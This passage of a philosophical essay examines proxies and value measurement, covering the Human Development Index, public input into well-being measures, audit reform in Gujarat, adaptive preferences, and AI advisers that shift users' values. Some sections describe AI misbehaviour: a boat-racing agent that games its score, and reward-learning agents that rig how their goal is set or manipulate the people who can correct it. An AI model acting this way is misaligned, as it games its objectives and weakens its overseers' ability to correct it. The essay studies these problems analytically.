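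The mud might have some value as a way to avoid pain, though Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen doubt even this, since without the saucer you would not be in trouble in the first place. Either way, this does not help to explain what is valuable for its own sake. The demon may demand that you prefer the mud for its own sake, and you would then have a reason to do so although the mud has no such value.

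The problem also arises without a demon. Hedonists believe that only pleasure is valuable for its own sake, but many of them accept Sidgwick's point that people who think only about pleasure get less of it. They therefore have a reason to pursue knowledge for its own sake. If having such a reason made knowledge valuable for its own sake, hedonism would be false by definition. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that hedonism may well be false, but that a definition of "value" should not settle the question.

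A natural solution is to count only reasons that come from the object and exclude those that come from having the attitude, a distinction Derek Parfit had drawn between reasons for desires. This seems promising for the saucer of mud, because the reason to prefer the mud is the effect of the preference. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think the solution makes little progress. One difficulty is that people can easily redescribe a fact about the attitude as a fact about the object. For example, the mud has the feature that preferring it will save you from pain.

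Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen find another solution more attractive, in which a reason of the right kind must both justify the attitude and be what the person favours the object for. When a mathematician admires a proof for its simplicity, the simplicity does both. The demon's threat may justify preferring the mud, but it is not something you would like about the mud. Even this test fails in special cases, such as when a demon promises to reward you if you admire him for offering that reward. His offer would justify your admiration and be what you admired him for, but it would not make him admirable. They end by doubting whether the problem has a general solution.

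Other philosophers think the demon gives you a reason only to *want* to prefer the mud, or to try to, and no reason to prefer it. This is somewhat plausible, because most people could not start to prefer mud just by noticing that the preference would be useful, and might have to visit a hypnotist. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reject this solution, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a reason for an attitude.

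People can often recognise a wrong kind of reason without a general theory. If a panel of professors is paid for each paper it grades outstanding, the payment gives it a reason to award the grade that has nothing to do with the paper's quality. A grade awarded for that reason does not make the paper good. This is true even if research is good partly because experts would admire it, since their admiration would have to be for the paper rather than the fee.

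However, a payment does not spoil every response that follows it. A journal might pay a referee to read a difficult proof, and she might come to admire its simplicity. MacIntyre hoped that the candy would have a similar effect on the child learning chess. One useful test is whether the response would change if the payment stayed the same and the work got worse. The referee would stop admiring the proof if she found a serious error, but the writers' friends in the studio audience would keep laughing at worse jokes.

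### If there are no true values

A proxy seems to fail only if there is some good that it diverges from. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, for example, assumed a true utility function that stays fixed while people maximise something else. The AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner questioned this assumption in *Reducing Goodhart*, a 2021 essay series about machines that learn what people value. People's choices are inconsistent, so anyone who infers values from them has to decide how to model a person, how to resolve the conflicts and how to extend the results to unfamiliar situations. Different decisions can lead to very different values, and Steiner thinks no single way of making them is the correct one. If people have no "True Values", it is unclear what it means for a proxy to fail to match them.

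One reader replied that the argument from Goodhart's law assumes true values only to show how hard the task is. A proof that a task is impossible is stronger if it holds even under assumptions that would make the task easier. If proxies go wrong even when there is a definite good to aim for, removing the definite good will not make them safe. The same reader objected that Steiner had mostly shown that true values would be hard to infer, which does not prove that they don't exist.

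The reply shows why someone can accept Goodhart's law without believing in true values, but it leaves unclear what proxy failure would be if there were no true values. Removing the standard also doesn't always make things harder. A fair lottery, for example, cannot pick the wrong winner because there is no right one. The reader allowed for something like this by adding that the difficulty might become different instead of worse.

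Steiner's essays contain part of an answer, which is that many failures happen because people were wrong about what would happen. Researchers at OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. The boat went round in circles collecting the same three bonuses, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. On any sensible account of their aims, the researchers did not want this, just as the officials in Hanoi did not want rat farms. When a result is worse on every reasonable account of people's values, they can call it a proxy failure without deciding which account is correct.

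The harm is less clear in other cases. When rankings led American law schools to move scholarship money from applicants who needed it to applicants with high test scores, the schools did worse by one account of what scholarships are for and perhaps better by another. If neither account takes priority, the schools gave up one possible good for another, and calling this a failure assumes that the first account is right.

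## Measures built on judgements of value

People who build a measure of something valuable often have to choose between rival accounts of it before they collect any data. A magazine can't rank law schools until someone decides how much weight to give aid for poor students relative to high test scores. The same problem arises with well-being, health and development. Philosophers call these thick concepts because they describe and evaluate at once. A doctor who calls a child healthy is describing the child's body and also judging that it is as it should be.

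The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, uses the term "mixed claims" for scientific findings that depend on concepts involving value judgements. One example is the finding that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Researchers can test this only after deciding what well-being is. Some psychologists define it as a favourable balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, others as satisfaction with one's life, and others as a kind of flourishing that includes competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth makes people better off depends partly on which of these one calls well-being.

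### The price of a year in Zimbabwe

Since 1990, the United Nations Development Programme has ranked countries by its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per head. Statisticians can measure each of these without defining development, but to combine them they have to decide how much each one matters.

The UNDP first converts each component to a score between 0 and 1 for how far a country has got from a fixed minimum to a fixed maximum. Income enters as a logarithm, so each doubling counts equally. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores, so a country that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0 would have had the same index, 0.6, as one that scored 0.6 on everything. Critics had objected to this averaging from the start. In 2010 the UNDP switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three scores, which gives the first country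 0 and leaves the second at 0.6.

This looks like an improvement, and in one respect it is. But the economist Martin Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, worked out what the new formula implies about the value of a longer life. Suppose that life expectancy in a country falls by a year. How much would average income have to rise to leave the index unchanged? The 2010 minimums were 20 years of life and $163 of income per head. If Y is a country's income per head and L its life expectancy, the answer for small changes is

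Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Education cancels out. In Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, income was about $176 and life expectancy about 47, so a year of life comes to 176 × 0.077 / 27, or about 50 cents. Ravallion's own figure is $0.51. In the richest countries it is about $9,000. By this standard, a policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents a year and shortened the average life by a year would have promoted human development.

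The figure is so low because Zimbabwe's income was barely above the minimum, which gave it an income score of about 0.01. When scores are multiplied, the effect of changing one depends on the proportion by which it changes. Losing a year of life cuts the life score by just under 4 per cent, and about 50 cents of extra income raises such a tiny income score by the same proportion. The result therefore depends heavily on the minimum chosen. The UNDP had used the lowest income on record, which was Zimbabwe's own in 2008. With a minimum of $100, a year of life there would have come to about $3.70. With the 2010 minimums and maximums but the old arithmetic mean, it would have been about $18, or a tenth of the average income.

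Some difference in this value between countries is reasonable, since an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. But the implied value of a year of life was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, while average income was only 460 times higher. Ravallion points out that a poor country's index could still rise with a little economic growth even if its health system collapsed.

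Francisco Rodriguez, defending the index, replied to an earlier version of this criticism that such trade-offs were irrelevant to the index and that calculating them was incorrect. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that the UNDP had changed the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs. Ravallion seems right, because any formula that combines these three components into a single ranking of countries has to treat some gain in income as making up for a lost year of life, whether or not anyone chose the amount.

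It is harder to say what the formula should be. Ravallion preferred an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* also finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs, but that the official index produces more sensible rankings. It shows how to build an index that avoids both faults. But judging whether a trade-off or a ranking is sensible requires an idea of development that doesn't come from either formula.

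### How the caveats get lost

Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, expected that most users would not realise that the new index gave much less weight to longevity in poor countries. Governments still cared intensely about their rank in the index, as Nguyen observed.

In *The Seductions of Quantification*, the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry describes how this happens with international indicators in general. An indicator's builders usually know its weaknesses, such as missing data and doubtful proxies. But policy makers and the public typically use the number without these caveats and treat it as a plain fact. Governments also have their own reasons to leave the caveats out. The New Republic's *Why Do-Gooders Love Development Statistics* describes representatives of India, Ukraine, Indonesia and other countries who told investors and journalists only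 about their best rankings.

Merry spent six years studying indicators of human rights, sex trafficking and violence against women, and found that such indicators also become harder to change over time. At first, experts argue openly about what to count. After two or three decades the framework is usually settled, and critics often manage only to add a variable. People who have built similar indicators before have the most say, and anyone who can't pay for a new survey has to use existing data. At a meeting in Geneva in 2009, about twenty people discussed how to measure violence against women. Those from Italy, Canada and the United States could report on surveys their countries had already run, while those from poorer countries had no such experience.

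One of Merry's comparisons shows what this can leave out. In New York, fourteen survivors of domestic violence interviewed seventy-five others about the city's family courts. They heard about women who had lost custody of their children to the men who beat them, and about court buildings where they did not feel safe. At about the same time, a United Nations office drew up indicators for use in any country. One was the share of investigations of police and other law enforcement officials that led to discipline or prosecution. Another was the share of new recruits to certain professions who had completed a course on violence against women. The UN indicators allow comparisons between countries, which the New York interviews do not, but they would not have revealed the problems those women described.

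### Letting the public choose

One way to keep values out of such measures is to make every finding conditional. The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued in 1961 that scientists can estimate how far something meets a standard without endorsing the standard. A psychologist would then report only that *if* well-being is satisfaction with life, long commutes reduce it. Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose which of many possible standards to study. Researchers also can't have philosophers settle that choice once at the outset, because similar choices come up throughout the work. They also learn about values from facts. Psychologists came to see secure attachment as crucial to a child's well-being partly because they knew what had happened to orphans in institutions.

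Alexandrova therefore accepts mixed claims but wants to guard against researchers imposing a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or taking a view without noticing. She reports that an economist at the British Treasury told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means", which is operationalism applied to public policy.

She proposes three steps. Researchers should state the values their measures assume. They should then check whether a finding holds on all the main accounts of the good, in which case the disagreement between those accounts doesn't matter. If it doesn't hold on all of them, researchers should put the choice to a public deliberation that includes scholars, the people doing the measuring, the officials who will use the results and a representative sample of the people affected. Her example is a consultation from 2010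 to 2012 in which Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public whether its proposed list of the elements of well-being was complete. The final measure included happiness and life satisfaction as well as life expectancy and educational achievement. A list like this shows which things matter, but not how much of one would make up for losing another, which was the difficulty with the Human Development Index.

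Such a deliberation can settle which measure is official, if the public has agreed to the procedure, but it can only provide evidence about whether that measure captures well-being. A lonely man's life doesn't go well just because he scores high on the measure. Alexandrova seems to accept this. She writes in *Can the science of well-being be value free?* that the legitimacy of the science does not depend on getting well-being "right", and she says elsewhere that consulting people need not assume that well-being is whatever they say it is. Deliberation can therefore give people a reason to accept a measure as fair, but they might all agree on a poor one.

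### A charity and a clinic

Alexandrova and Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, tried a small-scale version of this with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in sudden financial difficulty. The charity wanted to know whether its work helped its clients to thrive, and first had to decide what thriving was. It surveyed its users and received 1,550 replies. A working group of clients, staff and academics then conducted 23 interviews with one another and agreed on an account of thriving, which they revised with twelve more people who had experienced hardship. The project paid participants for their time with grant money.

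The group produced a detailed idea of thriving and some possible questions, but at the time of writing it had no tested scale. Alexandrova and Fabian admit this, and they also admit that such exercises can turn into public relations. They think a measure developed with the public may have to give up some technical quality. Patients often help design medical questionnaires at the start, but statisticians can later drop an item if the answers don't fit the expected pattern, even if the patients thought it essential. Alexandrova and Fabian want patients to have some say in that decision too.

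The second project began with existing questionnaires. Foundry is a network of centres in British Columbia that offers health and social services to people aged 12 to 24. *The role of ethical and social values in psychosocial measurement* (Rodriguez Duque, Tal and Barbic, 2023) describes how Foundry's staff used the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. It asks how often the respondent has had each of nine problems in the past two weeks and adds up the answers. One item asks about trouble concentrating on things such as reading a newspaper, which few teenagers do. The questionnaire also asked only about problems, while staff tried to build on young people's strengths as well. A distressed teenager who learns that she has "18" of depression may start to think of depression as a fixed thing that she has a certain amount of.

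The researchers wrote a guidebook and tried out a training course with 21 clinicians. They also proposed a procedure called ethical iterations, in which an organisation examines the values behind a measure, gathers evidence about its effects and what the people concerned care about, and then revises the values and the measure. The organisation repeats this regularly. Foundry might keep the PHQ-9 but have staff discuss the answers with each client, or it might change some items or choose a different questionnaire. The proposal is sensible, but the researchers do not report a full round of it and assume for simplicity that everyone's values can eventually be reconciled, so it is unclear how the procedure would deal with people who go on disagreeing.

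### The earthquake objection

Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, objects that all these proposals assume a sound quantity can be developed in different ways to suit different groups' values. Nobody has shown that this is possible, and sound quantities are so hard to build that physicists sometimes took centuries over one.

Ohnesorge has a demanding standard for what counts as a quantity. Equal differences between the numbers must represent equal differences in the thing measured, as they do with temperature, where the step from 10 to 15 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 25. Measurements should also agree across instruments and conditions. He doubts that any scale of well-being or mental health has met this standard, so in his view the projects with Turn2us and Foundry can't show that such measurement is possible.

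His own example is the size of earthquakes. Early scales measured intensity, meaning the shaking and damage at a particular place. The Rossi-Forel scale had ten levels, with signs ranging from instrument readings to "general panic". Residents could check most of these signs themselves, and scientists relied on their reports. Maps based on these reports helped locate faults and showed where it was dangerous to build. But nobody could say whether the step from level III to level IV was as large as the step from VII to VIII, and the signs did not always increase together.

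In 1935 Charles Richter published a scale that gave each earthquake a single number, calculated from the largest wave on a seismogram and the distance to the earthquake. Keiiti Aki later measured earthquakes at their source, multiplying the area of the fault that slips by how far it slips and by the rigidity of the rock. This quantity can be measured consistently all over the world and has helped scientists study the inside of the Earth, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know which streets are dangerous. Seismologists had succeeded by changing what "size" meant and leaving out what residents cared about. To reduce the risks, they had to revive intensity scales in this century, using reports from the public.

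Ohnesorge concludes that if quantifying something often means abandoning the values that made people want to measure it, supporters of public involvement must either stop demanding that measures reflect those values or accept that scientists often should not quantify.

But this single example shows at most that the routes are sometimes closed, not that they often are. The shaking at a given spot can also be measured, as ground acceleration, which is much closer to what residents wanted to know than the energy released miles below them. In measuring that energy, seismologists may have found a second thing worth measuring rather than the only way to measure the shaking.

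A fault slips by a certain distance whatever anyone thinks of it, so seismologists could redefine "size" and still be studying something real and useful. A psychologist who redefined "well-being" as something stable and precise that nobody had reason to want would no longer be studying well-being, and governments that used the new measure to improve people's lives would be improving something else. Leaving people's values out of the definition is therefore reasonable in a theory of earthquakes, but it defeats the purpose of measuring well-being.

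This difference doesn't answer Ohnesorge's main point, however, because it gives no reason to think that well-being can be a quantity. Rodriguez Duque and colleagues note that theories of how people answer questionnaires are still so loose that measures can develop in many directions, and they think this leaves room for values. Ohnesorge could reply that the measures are free to diverge because none of them yet measures a quantity. Makers of thermometers, which do measure one, have much less freedom. The Human Development Index has a similar weakness. Years and dollars are sound quantities, but no experiment has shown that development is the geometric mean of the index's scores for life expectancy, schooling and income, so there is little reason to think that a rise of 0.05 is the same amount of development everywhere.

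Supporters of public involvement can accept the second half of the dilemma more easily than Ohnesorge suggests. A charity may only need to know whether a client is doing better than last month, which requires scores that can be ranked but not equal steps between them. Alexandrova and Fabian expressly allow that their process might end with no measure at all. But supporters can't consult people about a questionnaire and then average the answers as if the steps between scores were equal.

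### Who can change a measure

Much of this debate is about who should design a measure, but control over its later use may matter more. Nobody at Foundry designed the PHQ-9, yet staff and clients could still decide when to use it, how to interpret a score and whether to look for something better. Residents of earthquake zones lost little when Richter devised a scale that was no use to them, but more when the older scales that did serve them fell into neglect. Ohnesorge suggests that researchers might be free to depart from people's values while building a scale, provided that it serves those people's interests in the medium or long term, but he leaves open how to ensure this.

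A single consultation before the launch is not enough, because value judgements continue after it. The UNDP changed the implied price of a year of life twenty years after it first published its index. People affected by a measure need to find out about such changes and have some way to reopen the question before the framework becomes fixed, as Merry describes. They also need to keep some other way of judging the good, such as the interviews in New York, so that they have something to compare the number with.

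Frequent revision also causes problems. Nobody can follow a trend if the measure changes every year, and Foundry's managers wanted comparable figures partly to show funders what the centres achieved. Those who control a measure may also have an interest in what it shows. Turn2us found that standard questions about well-being were not sensitive enough to the help it gave. The questions may well have been too crude to register what a grant does for someone who can't pay the electricity bill, but the grants may also have made little difference to well-being. A charity free to replace any measure that showed no effect would never find that out.

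## When those being judged can steer the judgement

A charity that drops a questionnaire because it shows no benefit is changing the rule by which it is judged, and it has an interest in which rule it ends up with. This differs from the gaming of the tail count in Hanoi, where the rule stayed the same and residents found easy ways to score well under it.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem mathematically. The paper is about machines that learn what their users want while acting on what they have learned so far, but its main example is a child who asks a parent for career advice.

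### Choosing whom to ask

The child cannot decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. She will ask one parent, who will give a definite answer, and adopt that answer as her goal. Success comes more easily in banking, so she will score 10 if she aims to be a banker and only 1 if she aims to be a doctor. Whether she can steer the process depends on what she expects her parents to say.

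Suppose she knows that her parents agree, but not on what, and thinks either answer equally likely. Asking one parent tells her what both think, so it makes no difference which one she asks. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable, because the world fixes the goal and she can only find out what it is. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

Here R is a goal, h is the history of what the agent has done and observed, and μ is one way the world might be. The sum runs over all possible μ. The agent's actions affect h, and so what she knows about the world, but not P(R | μ), the probability that R is the right goal in world μ.

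Now suppose that the parents make up their minds independently, and that each is as likely to say one thing as the other. Whichever parent she asks, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half, so she cannot push the result either way. A process is unriggable if the goal that the agent can expect to end up with, on average, does not depend on what she does:

Σ P(h | π) × e(h) is the same for every π.

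Here π is a policy, the agent's plan of action, and e(h) is the probability-weighted average of the goals she might have after history h. The sum runs over all complete histories, and the condition must hold at every stage.

The child can still influence this process. In a world where her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", she becomes certain that she should be a banker if she asks her mother, or a doctor if she asks her father. That world cannot have fixed her goal before she asked, because it would have had to fix both careers as her goal.

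If she knows beforehand that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", the process is riggable, which means that its expected result depends on the actions of the agent who will act on it. She can choose her career by choosing which parent to ask, and she asks her mother. She can rig the process even if she is unsure of the answers. If her mother were 80 per cent likely to say "banker" and her father 30 per cent likely, she could expect 8.2 points from asking her mother and 3.7 from asking her father.

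| What the child expects | Chance of "banker" from her mother | Chance of "banker" from her father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her parents agree | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Her parents decide independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

She can rig the process only because a parent's answer determines her goal. If she treated it merely as evidence of which career would suit her, an answer she could predict would teach her nothing. People who weigh evidence properly cannot expect it to move them towards a particular conclusion, because if they expected that, they would already have adjusted their view.

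The child also needs a motive to steer the judgement. In the example, she cares about doing well by whatever goal she ends up with, and she compares 10 points as a banker with 1 point as a doctor as if both were on the same scale. A child who only wanted to know which career was right would have no reason to prefer the parent with the easier answer. Most people probably have both attitudes to some degree. The office worker who enjoys reaching her targets, for example, has some reason to prefer a standard she can meet, whatever it measures.

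This motive can leave the child worse off by every standard she is considering. Suppose that asking her mother loses her one point under either goal. She will still ask her mother, since 9 points as a banker is more than 1 point as a doctor. Yet she would have done better by both the banker's and the doctor's standards if she had asked her father. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent who maximises expected reward under an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. They also proved that, for any riggable process, one can replace the goals, keeping the structure the same, so that the agent does make one.

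### Losing on purpose

An unriggable process can still leave an agent with a perverse goal. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its goal is to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, the agent can invert its goal, so that it scores when its opponent wins. The chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will invert its goal, because losing deliberately is much easier than winning. The formula misses this because it averages the goals without regard to which colour the agent is playing when it has each of them.

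Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process that gives the same expected goal after every history, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. An agent that maximises expected reward would behave the same way under either.

The example of the child with independent parents shows that the converse is weaker than it sounds. In the matching process, her true goal has to be one and a half times the banker's goal minus half the doctor's in the world where both parents favour banking, and half of each in a world where they disagree. When her mother says "banker", these two worlds are equally likely, and the average of their goals is exactly the banker's goal. But nobody would think that the child had discovered what she ought to want. The chess player's uninfluenceable counterpart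 would also lose on purpose.

### An envelope that nobody can rewrite

Armstrong and colleagues propose making the goal depend on what would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. They give the example of a machine that has to pursue a goal written in an envelope. If the goal is the one someone wrote an hour ago, the machine can only find out what it is. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the machine can write its own. But if the goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the machine on, it gains nothing by writing one, because its own note is no evidence of what someone else would have written.

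This was tried in a simulation. A program moves around a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father close by and the mother further away. The program loses 0.1 points with each move. In the version with the remedy, the right goal is whichever one the mother would name if the program went straight to her.

When both parents were sure to say "doctor", the ordinary program avoided asking either of them and so remained undecided between the two goals. It took the money and credited itself with 4.9 points, although it had earned −0.1 by the doctor's standard. The program with the remedy went straight for the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When the mother was sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary program visited the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, then took the money and earned 9.5. The program with the remedy skipped the visit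 and earned 9.9.

People do similar things. Someone who suspects what his doctor will say about his drinking puts off the appointment. A manager who wants to close an office hires a consultant known for recommending closures. A department that may choose the outside reviewers who advise it on what research to pursue can pick ones who admire the research it already does.

The remedy depends on the choice of default. In the simulation, the mother's answer was right only because the researchers had chosen a default route that led to her. If the route had led to the father, his answer would have been right. A process the agent cannot influence can also still set a bad goal, since the envelope may contain a foolish instruction that the agent cannot change.

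Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a process while it runs, it "will almost certainly be riggable". The agent can persuade, mislead or wear down anyone who can correct its goal. The designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to revise.

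Charitable trusts face the same choice. If the founder's will fixes the purpose permanently, the trustees cannot redirect the money to projects that suit them, but they also cannot respond when medicine has eliminated the disease the founder wanted to cure. If they may revise the purpose as they like, they can do both. A common compromise lets trustees propose a change but requires a court or regulator to approve it, so the purpose can be corrected, but not solely by the people who will spend the money.

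### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Preventing people from choosing their own judge can work well in practice. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants likely to cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. That is well below the usual cost of taking and analysing all the samples, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

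Working with the state's pollution regulator, they ran a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They picked about half of the plants at random for a new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
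- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Towards the end, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. These auditors had reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The auditors had also placed 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, at between 75 and 100 per cent of it, while the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. The auditors had evidently made up many of the readings. Their reports alone would not have proved this, since plants might clean up exactly as much as the law requires, or industry might have persuaded the state to set a limit that most plants could just meet.

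Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Firms that audited plants under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants that were not paying them, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme. Auditors under the new system still reported 39 per cent of plants as just under the particulate limit, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' readings.

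About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The proportion of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than 50 per cent over. A few plants with extreme readings account for part of the estimated reduction, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1 per cent of readings are capped.

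Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but nobody had assigned the bonus at random. The parts probably depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and checks would have less effect if plants could keep hiring auditors known for leniency. Two years may also be too short to tell whether the engineers would eventually collude with the auditors.

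The plants resembled the child who knows what each parent will say, except that they were not choosing their goal. The legal limit stayed the same, and they influenced only the report of whether they met it. Under the new system they could still affect the report, but mainly by polluting less, as the regulator wanted. Getting the limit raised would have been the equivalent of rigging in the full sense.

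The experiment also relied on measuring the smoke again. An auditor whose reading matches an independent one has probably told the truth. But if a university paid professors on a grading panel for agreeing with a second panel, they might learn to guess what other professors would say. Random assignment would be easier to copy, and it would at least stop researchers from choosing friendly judges.

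### Sour grapes

A judge's circumstances can also bias the judgement even when nobody is trying to influence it. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter from the reissue of his 1983 book, he asks why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have already adjusted to what they can get. On a utilitarian theory that counts only satisfied wants, keeping the fox from the grapes causes no loss of welfare, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he expected to go without them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

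The preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes* mentions the further difficulty that if people's preferences could adapt without limit, any policy would eventually satisfy them, so the advice to satisfy preferences would not help anyone choose between policies. By this standard, a government that waited for people to stop wanting the grapes would do as well as one that supplied them.

Adaptation to hardship complicates the consultations that Alexandrova recommends for measures of well-being. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out that people who have adapted to hardship may report more well-being than their circumstances warrant. If researchers ask them what a measure should include, they might also leave out things they gave up hoping for long ago, however fair the consultation is.

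Yet giving up on what one cannot have is often sensible. Someone who realises she will never be a concert pianist may set out to enjoy playing duets with friends, and Elster thinks such deliberate "character planning" is compatible with autonomy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees but argues that Elster never properly explains how this differs from the fox's case. The difference cannot be that the fox changed unconsciously, because people do not consciously decide to want food or sleep either, and nobody thinks hunger threatens their autonomy. Nor can it be that the pianist's new desires are ones she wants to have. Colburn cites Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to want to be an obedient wife, but who strongly wants not to wash the dishes. Her reluctance to wash them seems more her own than her wish to be rid of that reluctance.

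Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person must be unaware of what explains them. The fox can keep believing the grapes are sour only while he doesn't realise that he believes it because they are out of reach. The pianist, however, can know exactly why she took up duets and enjoy them just as much.

This suggests a practical test, which is to tell people why they probably have a preference and see whether it survives. According to *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), many preferences that philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational, and we can instead identify these by the person's own appraisal of them. That seems right for the pianist, but it is less reassuring for the woman in Friedman's example, who might approve of her obedience because her upbringing formed both the obedience and the standard by which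 she appraises it.

### Values that change unnoticed

Something similar may happen to people who rely on AI systems for advice. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that such systems can change people's values inauthentically. They admit that philosophers disagree about what makes a change of values authentic, but propose one basic condition, that the person should be able to become aware of the change. Otherwise she cannot judge whether the new value fits her practical identity, the central commitments that shape how she sees the world and decides what to do.

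They cite two experiments. In one, people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a writing assistant that favoured one side. They tended to take the assistant's side, both in their posts and when researchers later asked for their own opinions. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, compared with 30 per cent when it did not. In the other, people who classified medical images with help from a biased AI kept making the same kind of error in a second task without it.

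These results show that people can absorb a bias without noticing. They are weaker evidence that people's values change, because a view about social media is only partly a matter of values and classifying an image doesn't involve values. The researchers also tested people soon after they had used the AI, so it is a prediction that such shifts persist and accumulate over years. The people in the writing experiment could have become aware of the influence if someone had told them that the assistant was biased, so, strictly speaking, their change of opinion met the proposed condition. To exclude it, the condition would have to require that people actually notice the influence, which would also exclude most of the values they pick up from friends and parents.

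Aboodi objected in 2025 that inauthentic value change may be a problem when it results from manipulation but is not a separate problem. He also argued that worrying about authenticity and autonomy is peculiar to Western, educated and rich societies. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026), in *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, reply that alienation from one's own identity is a problem that AI designers should take into account. They had been especially concerned about people outside those societies, since language models tend to reflect American values.

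Nobody manipulated the fox, but he may not be a counterexample to Aboodi's view, because all that went wrong may be that he now has a false belief about the grapes. A better test is a change that involves neither manipulation nor error. Suppose a woman moves abroad and over ten years, without noticing, comes to care more about family and less about her career, as her neighbours do. If she is glad when an old friend points it out, it is hard to see what was wrong with the change. If she is dismayed, she has lost something she cared about, although nobody meant her to. Aboodi seems right about the case where she is glad, but if she is dismayed, on his view she still has no grounds for complaint. Her dismay does not depend on a Western ideal of autonomy, since someone could be just as dismayed to find that she had drifted away from her family's traditions.

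With commercial systems, it may be hard to separate drift from manipulation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system's objectives gradually become its users' preferences. The system then appears to give people what they want. Whether or not anyone planned this, a company that earns more from some preferences than from others has little reason to prevent it, and a user satisfaction survey would not reveal it.

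Asking people directly about their values does not avoid the problem, because other people can influence the answers. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) notes that people often reply with political slogans, such as "Family Values". A slogan may be shorthand for a considered view about children's welfare, or it may only signal which side someone is on. If a system cannot distinguish the two, whoever frames the question can influence which values the system attributes to people.

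In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, though, Lang (2026) defends a design in which an adviser, once it has a user, can take information from nobody else. He admits that checking whether a company has kept to the design is a separate and difficult problem. His critic Matthieu Queloz doubts that the user and the adviser could reason together as equals. If the user said she no longer valued something, the adviser could answer that she had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and she might find that hard to resist. Lang replies that she should find it hard to resist, just as she would if thirty close friends told her the same or if she found the pattern in her own diary.

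Strong evidence ought to be persuasive, as Lang says, but the 132 occasions are evidence of what she used to value. When someone's values are changing, their new choices will at first look like exceptions to their record. When Nguyen began to climb for elegance rather than difficulty, his earlier climbs would have counted as evidence against the change. The adviser also chooses which occasions to mention, whereas someone reading her own diary can turn to any page.

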